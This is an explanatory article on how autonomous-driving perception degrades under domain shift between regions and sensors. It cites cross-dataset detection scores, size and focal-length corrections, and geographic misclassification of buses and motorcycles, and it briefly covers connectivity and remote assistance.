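# How driving systems cope with unfamiliar roads and unreliable networks

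## What are domain shift and connectivity dependence?

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A car can encounter it by crossing into a country where trucks have a different shape, motorcycles outnumber bicycles, and a yellow line on the road has a different meaning. Connectivity dependence is a vehicle feature's reliance on a network connection. When the connection fails, the feature stops, weakens or goes out of date. For example, live advice from a person in a control room stops immediately, while a downloaded map gradually goes out of date.

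Both problems affect driverless vehicles, in which software does all the driving, and cars in which software helps a human drive.

### From sensor to steering

Suppose a car approaches a junction where a delivery rider on a motorcycle is pulling out from behind a parked truck. The car's cameras record colour and texture, including the red of the traffic light. Its lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects, even in bad weather, while satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that driving systems usually combine these data because each sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others.

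The perception system is the software that turns sensor data into a description of the objects, lanes and signals around the vehicle. It starts by detecting objects. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detectors moved from one setting to another, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) describe a detector as a function that maps an image x to a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a box around an object, c is a class such as "truck" or "motorcycle", and s is a confidence score. Tracking then links the boxes over time, so that the system treats the motorcycle as a single object with a speed and a heading. Prediction extends that track a few seconds ahead, in this example probably into the car's lane. The planning software picks a path and a speed that leave room for the rider, and the control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

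*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, describes detection, tracking and prediction as a one-way cascade.

Each stage works only with the output of the stage before it. Many detectors first generate candidate regions and then classify them, and Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if no candidate covers the motorcycle, even a better classifier cannot detect it. A box and a class label also leave out most of the surrounding scene, which might have helped the planner. Some errors, however, do not affect how the car drives. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If the model confuses it with another sign that also means stop, the car behaves correctly.

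Some developers now train the stages together, or train one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts these end-to-end systems with the older pipeline. They avoid passing only boxes and labels between stages, but they still learn from driving recorded in particular places, and Kapse adds that engineers find it harder to trace a bad decision to its cause.

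### When the new roads differ from the training roads

The source domain is the conditions in which a model was trained, and the target domain is the conditions in which people use it. Each example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with its correct label y. Training examples follow a joint distribution p_S(x, y), and examples from the target domain, here the new roads, follow p_T(x, y). Domain shift means that p_S and p_T differ. When they do, a test on held-out source data no longer predicts how well the model will do in the target domain.

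A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and researchers name each form of shift after the factor that changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the definitions used below.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. American and German trucks look different, but "truck" is the right label for both. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts all differ from what its designers expected.

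In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the appearance of each class does not. Suppose motorcycles make up 20% of two-wheelers in the source domain and 80% in the target domain, and a certain blurred silhouette is twice as likely to come from a motorcycle as from a bicycle. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the silhouette is a motorcycle is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third, on the source roads and 1.6/(1.6 + 0.2), or about 89%, on the target roads. The best guess therefore changes from bicycle to motorcycle, even though both vehicles look the same as before. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video, calls this prior shift. In an extreme case, a class is missing from the training data. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector that was not trained on electric scooters to label their riders as pedestrians.

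Concept shift occurs when the same input has a different correct answer in a new setting. A yellow line along the middle of an American road separates opposing traffic, but in Germany yellow lines, which can look identical, are temporary markings at roadworks and override the white ones. A model will not learn the German meaning from more images of German roads unless someone supplies that meaning through labels, rules or a map.

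Real journeys mix these forms, and researchers use the terms loosely. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats covariate shift, distributional shift and domain shift as names for the same thing. The distinctions still matter when choosing a fix. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, most methods that align the appearance of source and target data address covariate shift, and they can make a detector worse if they ignore a difference in class frequencies.

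Another division goes by physical origin. Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2025), in *3DLabelProp*, sort the shifts that affect lidar into sensor, appearance and scene shift:

- Sensor shift comes from the equipment: the type of lidar, its resolution and field of view, and its position on the vehicle. The makers of PandaSet, an American dataset, recorded the same streets at the same moment with a rotating and a solid-state lidar, and the two scans look noticeably different.
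- Appearance shift comes from how things look, as with the German and American trucks.
- Scene shift comes from what is present and where. Traffic lights are common in towns and rare on motorways. Pedestrians wander all over a university campus but mostly keep to the pavement in a suburb.

This scheme has no obvious place for the yellow line, whose meaning changes even though its appearance and position may not. It does show how comparisons between countries can mislead. Dataset makers have never agreed on a standard lidar set-up, so when a model does badly on another country's data, the different sensor may be as much the cause as the different roads.

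Changes in weather, light and season shift the data even in the same place. Darkness lowers contrast in camera images, low sun can dazzle a camera, fog and snow scatter lidar's laser pulses, and trees lose their leaves in winter. Darkness affects lidar far less than cameras because lidar supplies its own light.

Zero-shot transfer means using a model in a target domain without training it on any data from that domain. Domain adaptation means changing the trained model so that it works better in a given target domain, usually using examples from there.

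### Scoring a detector

To measure a loss in performance in a new place, researchers count a detection as correct when its intersection over union (IoU) reaches a chosen threshold. IoU is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together; in three dimensions, volumes replace areas. If a car covers 4 by 2 metres seen from above, and the predicted box is the same size but 1 metre too far forward, the overlap is 3 × 2 = 6 square metres, the combined area is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 square metres, and the IoU is 0.6. This detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.7.

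Average precision (AP) scores the whole list of detections. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector has found. Suppose a scene holds four cars and the detector returns five boxes, ranked from most to least confident. The fourth is the misplaced box from the example above.

| Box | IoU | Precision so far, threshold 0.5 | Recall so far, threshold 0.5 | Precision so far, threshold 0.7 | Recall so far, threshold 0.7 |
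|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Each newly found car raises recall by 0.25 and adds 0.25 times the precision at that point to AP. At the 0.5 threshold, this gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. At 0.7, the same boxes give 0.50. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, and many report the mean over all classes, written mAP.

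A fall in AP can therefore mean either that the detector missed cars or that it found them but drew the boxes badly. Standard AP also doesn't reflect danger. Abrecht and colleagues object that average scores give distant and nearby objects the same weight, although nearby ones usually matter more for safety.

### Who drives, and under what conditions

Driver assistance covers features that steer, brake or warn while a human driver remains responsible for driving. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions, without constant human supervision. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5. It excludes emergency braking from the levels because it intervenes only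 briefly, though in everyday usage emergency braking also counts as driver assistance.

The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system form its operational design domain (ODD). When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should come to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, called a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to make such a stop when it reaches the edge of its ODD, and to alert its remote operator if it has one.

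People specify an ODD, and a model may not be able to handle everything well inside it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned the rare sign because only a handful of training images show it. A check of position, weather and road type would flag the Chinese sign's surroundings but miss the rare European sign. Out-of-distribution detection, which recognizes at run time that an input is unlike the training data, is meant to catch such inputs.

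A person outside the vehicle can help through remote assistance, giving advice or permission while the vehicle drives itself, or through remote driving, steering and braking over a network. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the two roles separately, whereas the European rules of 2022 allow a remote operator to confirm a proposed manoeuvre at standstill but not to drive. International vocabulary is less settled. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The text put forward for those rules refers to remote functions nineteen times but defines only one such term, remote termination, according to a proposal posted by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

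### Where the two problems meet

Network coverage is part of the road environment, like lane markings or street lighting. It varies from road to road, and a manufacturer can make it a condition of the ODD. The European list of conditions that a vehicle must recognise includes rain, fog, light, lane markings and road category. The list is open-ended and does not mention coverage, although the same regulation names connectivity among the possible causes of a critical situation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further for automated valet parking, requiring any information the feature relies on from outside the vehicle to remain available while the feature runs. A car park operator can arrange this much more easily than anyone can on an open road.

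Unfamiliar conditions also make a driverless car more dependent on the network. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention and a safe fallback among the responses an out-of-distribution alarm may trigger. A car whose software cannot classify an obstacle may stop and send camera images to a remote assistant, who needs a working link to see them and reply. California therefore requires manufacturers to state the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant, and to describe how they tested that operations remain robust despite that delay.

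How often a vehicle needs help but has no link to get it depends on whether the two problems occur in the same places. The probability is P(help needed) × P(no link | help needed). Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle needs help on 1% of kilometres and that 5% of all kilometres lack a usable link. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on one kilometre in 2,000. If the link is missing on 25% of the kilometres where the vehicle needs help, they coincide on one in 400.

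There is some reason to expect unfamiliar scenes and poor connectivity to occur together. The six lidar datasets that Sanchez and colleagues compare come from urban, suburban and campus settings. None come from open countryside, where coverage may also be weaker because mobile operators have fewer customers to pay for masts. In cities, a street festival can fill the road with sights that are rare in training data while the crowd's phones congest the network that a remote assistant would use.

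## How much worse does 3D detection get in another region, and why?

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that a lidar detector trained on German roads scored 11.9 average precision (AP) on American data, compared with 85.3 for the same kind of detector trained on that data. They traced most of the loss to differences in car size. Later studies found similar losses but made the explanation less clear, because the datasets also differ in sensors and labelling.

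### Five datasets, tested against each other

Wang and colleagues used five public driving datasets. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear daytime weather. Argoverse comes from Miami and Pittsburgh, Lyft from Palo Alto, Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. They converted all five to one format, trained a separate copy of the lidar detector PointRCNN on each, and tested each copy on all five. The table gives 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for "easy" cars, meaning unobstructed ones within 30 metres.

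| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The fair comparison is between detectors tested on the same dataset. The nuScenes-trained detector scores the same on Lyft as on nuScenes, but lower than the 87.3 that a Lyft-trained detector reaches on Lyft. It scores no higher on nuScenes because the nuScenes data are hard. They come from a single 32-beam lidar, and a car in the Waymo data has about ten times as many lidar points on it.

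A detector trained on German data scores 73 points lower on Waymo than a locally trained one, 36 lower on Lyft, 30 lower on Argoverse and 25 lower on nuScenes. Detectors also lose between 12 and 45 points when transferred among the three wholly American datasets, so performance can drop sharply even within one country.

### Found, but boxed at the wrong size

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on KITTI at lower IoU thresholds to find out whether they were missing cars or drawing inaccurate boxes. Scores rose at once and levelled off below a threshold of about 0.4, where the four detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. This showed that the four were finding the German cars but drawing inaccurate boxes around them.

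The boxes were wrong largely because lidar captures only one side of a car. The detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data, and car sizes differ by region. The average labelled car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 in Waymo. When the researchers ran the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, it kept predicting boxes close to Waymo sizes.

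Small errors in length, width and height multiply into a large error in volume. Suppose an American pickup measures 5.3 by 2.0 by 1.9 metres, and a detector trained on German cars places a box of 4.0 by 1.7 by 1.5 metres entirely inside it. The overlap is the volume of the smaller box, 10.2 cubic metres, and the combined volume is that of the pickup, 20.1. Dividing the first by the second gives an IoU of about 0.51. At a threshold of 0.7, the pickup counts as missed and the box also counts as a false detection. Even a box the size of the average KITTI car, placed inside the average Waymo car, would reach only 0.53.

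Wang and colleagues then gave each detected car its true size, leaving the centre of its base and its heading as predicted. The German detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, but comparing 77.1 with the local detector's 85.3 slightly understates the remaining gap, since true sizes also improve a local detector's score. With true sizes on both sides, the German detector still trails the local one by between 9 and 13 points on each of the four other datasets. Size accounts for most of the gap on Waymo, but only about half on nuScenes.

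Newer detectors have the same weakness. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, trained three of them on Waymo, including one built on a transformer, and tested them on KITTI. These Waymo-trained detectors scored between 25.1 and 35.3 on easy cars, while versions trained on KITTI scored between 82.6 and 91.2. They estimated width worst, even though the end of a car that shows its width usually faces the sensor and collects plenty of points. Waymo's cars are on average 30% wider than KITTI's, but only 23% longer and 17% taller, and the detectors apparently relied on the width they had learned even where the sensor data could have corrected it.

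### Correcting the size

If the problem is mainly one of size, a correction should be cheap. Wang and colleagues tried several, starting from the difference between the mean car sizes of the two datasets:

Δ = (height, width, length)_target − (height, width, length)_source

The average car in Waymo's American data is 0.26 metres taller, 0.49 metres wider and 0.91 metres longer than the average car in KITTI's German data. The paper's main method, statistical normalization, enlarges each labelled KITTI car by these differences, stretches the lidar points inside the box to fit, and pastes them back into the scene. The detector then trains further on the altered scenes. This requires no labelled American scenes, only the mean size of an American car, and it raised the score on Waymo to 53.3.

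Training further on ten labelled Waymo scenes did better still, averaging 70.9 over five trials. The table shows the KITTI-trained detector's easy-car 3D AP under each correction.

| Tested on | No correction | Δ added to output | Training cars rescaled | Rescaled using sales figures | Ten labelled scenes | True sizes supplied | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 49.2 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
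| nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 23.5 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |

The simplest correction, adding Δ to every predicted box without retraining, made detection worse on three of the four datasets. The detector already adjusts its boxes partly to the new cars' size. For a 4.8-metre car, it might predict a length of 4.3 metres instead of its usual 3.9 because the visible points extend that far. Adding the full 0.9 metres then gives 5.2, which is too long. On Waymo, however, the same correction raised bird's-eye AP from 45.2 to 86.1, nearly closing the gap on that measure. Bird's-eye AP ignores height, so much of the remaining 3D error must be vertical.

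The sales-figures column matters most to a company with no labelled data from its next market. Wang and colleagues replaced the datasets' mean car sizes with those of cars sold in Germany and the United States. This worked almost as well as the dataset means on Lyft and slightly better on nuScenes, but reached only 22.8 on Waymo. Waymo's labelled cars are 2.11 metres wide on average, while cars sold in the United States average 1.93. Part of the size difference between datasets may therefore come from the labels. Waymo puts all kinds of vehicles in one class, and some Ford F-Series pickups are labelled as trucks in nuScenes but as cars in Argoverse.

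### Does the score overstate the danger?

To avoid hitting a parked car, a planner needs the position of the car's near side. The far side matters much less, yet 3D IoU weights both equally. *Detect Closer Surfaces That Can Be Seen* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection and proposed scores based directly on the near surfaces.

The small box inside the pickup, from the earlier example, has an IoU of 0.51 whether it shares the pickup's nearest corner or sits in the middle of the pickup. If the nearest corners coincide, the vehicle behind has the correct distance to the pickup's rear face. If the box sits in the middle, the rear face appears 65 centimetres further away than it is.

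The proposed measure compares the boxes as seen from above. It adds the distance in metres between the nearest corners of the true and predicted boxes to the distances from each of the two neighbouring predicted corners to the matching true face. The detection's score is 1/(1 + G), where G is this sum. With the near corners together, G is 0 and the score is 1. With the box in the middle, G is 0.67 + 0.65 + 0.15 = 1.47 and the score is about 0.41. AP is then calculated as usual, counting a detection as correct if its score is at least 0.7, which allows a total gap of up to 43 centimetres.

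Zhang and colleagues' own results show that the objection does not explain away the problem. If it did, the near-surface score would stay steady in a new place while 3D AP fell sharply. The table gives their figures for SECOND, a lidar detector, on KITTI's moderate cases.

| Training | 3D AP | Near-surface AP |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72.1 | 53.3 |
| Waymo | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Waymo, cars rescaled to KITTI's mean size | 55.5 | 20.5 |
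| Waymo, cars rescaled, with EdgeHead | 64.2 | 34.2 |

The imported detector loses about four fifths of its near-surface score, so it also misplaces the part of the car that matters most. The size correction recovers about three quarters of the lost 3D AP but less than a quarter of the lost near-surface AP.

This can happen because a box of exactly the right size can slide 69 centimetres along a 3.9-metre car before its IoU drops below 0.7. Correcting the size therefore lets many failed detections pass, even though the near face is still in the wrong place. EdgeHead, the extra stage that Zhang and colleagues added, refines the position of the box's nearest corner and the box's heading, but not its size. It improves both scores, though the near-surface score remains well below that of a local detector.

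These numbers are a limited guide to safety. The 43-centimetre tolerance is strict, and even the detector trained on KITTI reaches only 53.3. The detectors in the transfer tests were also trained on large cars and tested on smaller ones. A box that is too big tends to put the car's near face too close, which would make a vehicle brake early. A detector trained in Germany and used in the United States would tend to make the opposite and more dangerous error, but Zhang and colleagues did not train on KITTI in their transfer tests because its labels cover only the view ahead. Their measure also does not distinguish between errors that put a car too close and errors that put it too far away.

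### Geography or sensors?

All of the transfers so far change something besides the location. For example, KITTI has one 64-beam lidar, while Waymo combines five. To isolate the effect of geography, researchers need recordings made in different places with the same equipment.

The Waymo dataset allows a comparison between regions within one country. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) divided it into San Francisco and a suburban part, Phoenix and Mountain View, with similar numbers of scenes in each part. They trained a lidar detector on each part and on both together. They scored detection by average precision (AP), weighted by how accurately the detector predicted each object's heading.

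| Object | Tested in | Trained in San Francisco | Trained in suburbs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Suburbs | 36.7 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Vehicles | San Francisco | 49.2 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| Pedestrians | Suburbs | 19.9 | 20.6 | 25.7 |
| Pedestrians | San Francisco | 47.6 | 29.7 | 46.0 |

For vehicles, moving a detector between San Francisco and the suburbs lowers its score by about 7 points in either direction, or roughly 15% of the local score. The German detector lost far more on Waymo, 86%, but here the sensors, labelling rules and national car market are the same. For pedestrians, the suburban detector loses 18 points in San Francisco, while the San Francisco detector loses almost nothing in the suburbs. Much of this difference may come from the amount of training data, since the San Francisco set contains about 2 million pedestrian labels and the suburban set only 210,000.

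This split cannot show how much more detection accuracy drops when the new region is in another country. The nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore would suit such a test better, but Wang and colleagues pooled the data from the two cities.

Other experiments keep the regions fixed and change the sensor data. Wang and colleagues trained a second detector, PIXOR, on Waymo, and it scored 9.8 in bird's-eye AP on KITTI's easy cars. When they resampled the point clouds to a common number of points, the score rose to 28.6. But when they trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, resampling lowered the score from 28.3 to 13.4. Point density clearly affects transfer, but equalizing it does not reliably improve results.

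Yucedag (2025), in *OLISTER*, used the driving simulator CARLA to vary one factor at a time, and found that the effect of lidar resolution levelled off between 32 and 64 channels. Changes in resolution disproportionately affected the detection of small objects. But the difference between simulated and real lidar data had a much larger effect than resolution, so the simulator is better for separating causes than for predicting how much worse detection will get on real roads.

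Camera detectors depend even more on the set-up. *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, showed this in 2023 with KITTI and KITTI-360, two datasets recorded in the same city with cameras of different focal lengths. A camera detector trained on KITTI-360 scored 3.2 mean AP on KITTI, compared with 24.5 for one trained on KITTI itself.

An object's height in pixels equals the focal length (in pixels) times its real height, divided by its distance. A car 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away appears 155 pixels high with Waymo's focal length of about 2,070 pixels, but 95 pixels high with the nuScenes focal length of about 1,260. A detector that learned to judge distance from Waymo's images would place the car in the nuScenes image about 33 metres away.

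To test the effect of focal length directly, Zheng and colleagues took a detector trained on Waymo and digitally zoomed Waymo's own test images. Its score fell from 57.7 at the original focal length to 12.5 at 1,780 and 0.6 at 1,500, even though the roads and cars were the same. Resizing images to a common focal length recovered much of the performance lost between datasets. The KITTI-360 detector rose from 3.2 to 34.6 on KITTI, and a Waymo detector rose from 8.9 to 37.8 on Argoverse 2, where a detector trained on that dataset scored 48.0.

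A detector that uses both cameras and lidar does not necessarily transfer better than one that uses lidar alone. When Zhang, Lee and colleagues added camera images to a lidar detector trained on nuScenes, it did about as well as the lidar-only version on nuScenes but much worse on KITTI.

A manufacturer entering a new country would normally use the same cameras and lidars there. Comparisons between public datasets therefore probably overstate how much worse its detection would get, and for camera systems they may mostly measure the effect of changing the camera.

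### Scores in 2026

Current methods build in some of these corrections and still lose a lot of accuracy. *MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use video from a single camera, on nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and the Chinese dataset ONCE. It reports the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mean AP with errors in position, size and heading. NDS matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres when calculating AP, so a wrong box size lowers AP less than it does under 3D IoU.

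Kotb and colleagues' baseline, StreamPETR, scored 28.5 when trained and tested on nuScenes and averaged 12.1 on the other three datasets. They found a cause unrelated to car size. Detectors of this type start from a fixed set of candidate positions, which training concentrates inside the training camera's field of view. On ONCE, whose camera is wider, the labelled objects spread across 92 degrees but StreamPETR's detections covered only 73, so it missed objects at the edges.

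MAGneT-3D generates new candidates from each image. It also predicts distance divided by focal length, then multiplies the result by the camera's actual focal length. It averages 18.6 on the three unseen datasets, compared with 32.9 in its training domain. Without the focal-length step, the average on the unseen datasets drops to 14.8.

Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) studied lidar segmentation in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*. In segmentation, a model gives every lidar point a class such as "car" or "sidewalk". The score is the mean IoU over the classes. There are no boxes, so errors in estimating the hidden size of a car don't affect the score. The table compares transferred models with models that the same method produced from local data.

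| Method and score | Trained on | Tested on | Transferred | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGneT-3D, camera boxes (NDS) | nuScenes | Waymo | 17.2 | 39.3 |
| MAGneT-3D, camera boxes (NDS) | nuScenes | Lyft | 19.5 | 34.5 |
| MAGneT-3D, camera boxes (NDS) | Waymo | nuScenes | 18.8 | 32.9 |
| MAGneT-3D, camera boxes (NDS) | Lyft | Waymo | 11.6 | 39.3 |
| Rist and colleagues, lidar points (mean IoU) | KITTI | Waymo | 36.0 | 73.7 |
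| Rist and colleagues, lidar points (mean IoU) | KITTI | nuScenes | 34.5 | 70.9 |
| Rist and colleagues, lidar points (mean IoU) | nuScenes | Waymo | 52.5 | 73.7 |
| Rist and colleagues, lidar points (mean IoU) | Waymo | nuScenes | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The German KITTI data again transfer worst among the lidar results, keeping about half of the local score, while transfers between nuScenes and Waymo keep about 70%. Rist and colleagues also trained their models to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, to make them less sensitive to a particular lidar's scan pattern. This added 7 or 8 points between nuScenes and Waymo but nothing in the transfers from KITTI. Because all three datasets have different scan patterns, the researchers suspect that KITTI's difficulty comes more from its scenes and geography. KITTI mixes city streets with highways and thinly populated areas, whereas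 the other two datasets come mainly from dense cities. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation and caution that KITTI's small variety of test scenes may distort the results.

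## Which road users, signs and signals are misread in other countries?

Camera models trained in Europe recognise people and cars about equally well on every continent, but they often mislabel buses, trucks and motorcycles. Signs and signals can also be misread, because two countries may use different designs for the same rule, or similar designs for different rules.

### Six European models on six continents

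*Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) tested six models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The test used 10,547 street images with known locations from Mapillary Vistas, which covers six continents. Four of the models outline each object pixel by pixel, and the other two only draw boxes around objects.

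For each real object, the researchers took the highest IoU among predictions of the right class, or zero if there were none, and averaged these values by class and continent. They avoided AP because it can hide differences. If a model's bus boxes reach an IoU of 0.1 in Africa and 0.4 in Asia, AP at a threshold of 0.5 is zero in both. However, their measure ignores false alarms.

A low score can mean a bad outline or a wrong label. To separate the two, Nair and colleagues merged similar classes in both the predictions and the correct answers, then scored again. They merged cars, buses and trucks into one class, motorcycles with bicycles, and persons with riders. For example, if a model outlines a bus with an IoU of 0.6 but labels it a car, the bus scores zero before the merge, because no bus prediction overlaps it, and 0.6 afterwards. Any gain comes from objects that the model had found but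 mislabelled, apart from occasional cases where a neighbouring vehicle's outline now counts.

The table shows mean IoU before and after merging for one of the models, OneFormer with a Swin-L backbone.

| Class | Europe | North America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Car | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
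| Bus | 0.43 → 0.54 | 0.28 → 0.54 | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.17 → 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.33 → 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.34 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Rider | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.29 → 0.43 |

Poor image quality in some regions can't explain the pattern, since scores for people and cars in the same images barely vary by region. Cars cause much less trouble here than in the 3D tests, where the detector had to estimate the size of their hidden sides.

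Nair and colleagues measured the gap by dividing the standard deviation of the six continental scores by their mean. For buses, merging cuts this ratio from about 0.26 to 0.03, so they attribute about 90% of the gap to classification errors. Of the five affected classes, bicycles have the lowest share (10% for outlines and 19% for boxes) and buses have the highest (90% and 88%).

Those ranges describe only the Swin-L model. For Mask-RCNN, an older design, the share for boxes is only 15% to 29%. For Faster-RCNN, merging widened the bus gap by 32%, because it raised the score more in Africa (0.36 to 0.61) than in Europe (0.30 to 0.43). Mislabelling was common in every model, but its share of the gap varied widely. The African figures are also rough, because they come from 154 images containing 80 buses and 24 bicycles.

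Many of the mislabelled African buses were minibuses, which are common there and resemble large European cars or vans. European annotators might have labelled the same vehicles as cars, so some of these errors reflect different definitions of "bus". Motorcycles in Africa and Asia often have thin wheels, and the model misclassified them as bicycles. This confusion explains only part of the problem in Africa, where the motorcycle score stays well below the European one even after the motorcycle and bicycle classes are merged.

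Vehicle types also differ in frequency between regions, and this label shift could explain some of the loss. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) examined the effect in *GeoNet*, using non-driving photographs. A classifier trained on American photographs correctly identified 56% of objects in the United States and 37% in Asia. Balancing the class frequencies reduced the gap from 19 points to 15. For types of place, such as markets and living rooms, it reduced the gap from 20 points to 13. Most of the loss remained, which suggests that differences in the objects and their surroundings matter more than how often each class occurs.

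### When a wrong label matters

A driving system that labels a minibus as a car will normally avoid hitting it, because the planner avoids any solid object. The label matters more for predicting what the object will do next. Suppose a two-wheeler is waiting at a side road, 6 metres from the car's path. A motorcycle accelerating at 3 metres per second squared reaches the path in 2 seconds, while a bicycle accelerating at 1 metre per second squared takes about 3.5 seconds. A system that mistakes the motorcycle for a bicycle may treat the gap as safe when it isn't. Once the rider is moving, tracking measures the speed directly and the label matters less.

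The label can also determine which rules apply. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children off, and a system that labels the bus as a truck will not apply that rule.

Nair and colleagues suggest considering coarser labels, such as "four-wheeler" for cars, buses and trucks, when using a regional model elsewhere without retraining. This prevents many wrong labels but discards the information that the predictor and planner need in these two examples. Even a correct label may not be enough for a good prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that the main datasets of driving behaviour come from a handful of American and European cities and Singapore. It adds that models trained on American highways may produce implausible behaviour in South and Southeast Asian traffic, where many kinds of vehicle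 share the same space.

### Vehicles with no label

If a detector's training labels do not include the auto-rickshaw, the three-wheeled taxi common in India, it can only classify one as something else or treat it as background. Treating it as background is worse, because the planner may then receive no information about the vehicle.

The India Driving Dataset (IDD) was an early attempt to fill such gaps. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) reports that the dataset's makers drove a car with a front-facing camera through urban and rural areas of Hyderabad and Bangalore. The roughly 10,000 labelled images include auto-rickshaws and traffic that does not keep to lanes. Among IDD's successors, IDD-3D adds lidar and DriveIndia mainly supplies camera images, according to *Eyes All Around* (2026).

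*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on Indian traffic, using about 46,000 labelled images from 3,679 fixed street cameras in Bengaluru. Its 14 vehicle classes include auto-rickshaws and tempo-travellers, a type of minibus. Detectors trained on Chinese highway cameras, with only four vehicle classes, scored 33.6 mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95), while those trained on the Bengaluru images scored 83.8. The gap remained large after the researchers allowed for the missing classes, so new vehicle types were not the main cause.

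Sharma and colleagues also tested other training data on about 3,000 expert-labelled images from Bengaluru:

- The best detector trained on IDD scored 46. IDD has the right vehicles, but its camera sat 1 to 2 metres above the road, while street cameras hang at 4 to 8 metres and look down.
- The best detector trained on TrafficCAM, a set of Indian street-camera images, scored 39 despite matching both the country and the viewpoint. The researchers blame its small size and narrow range of views.
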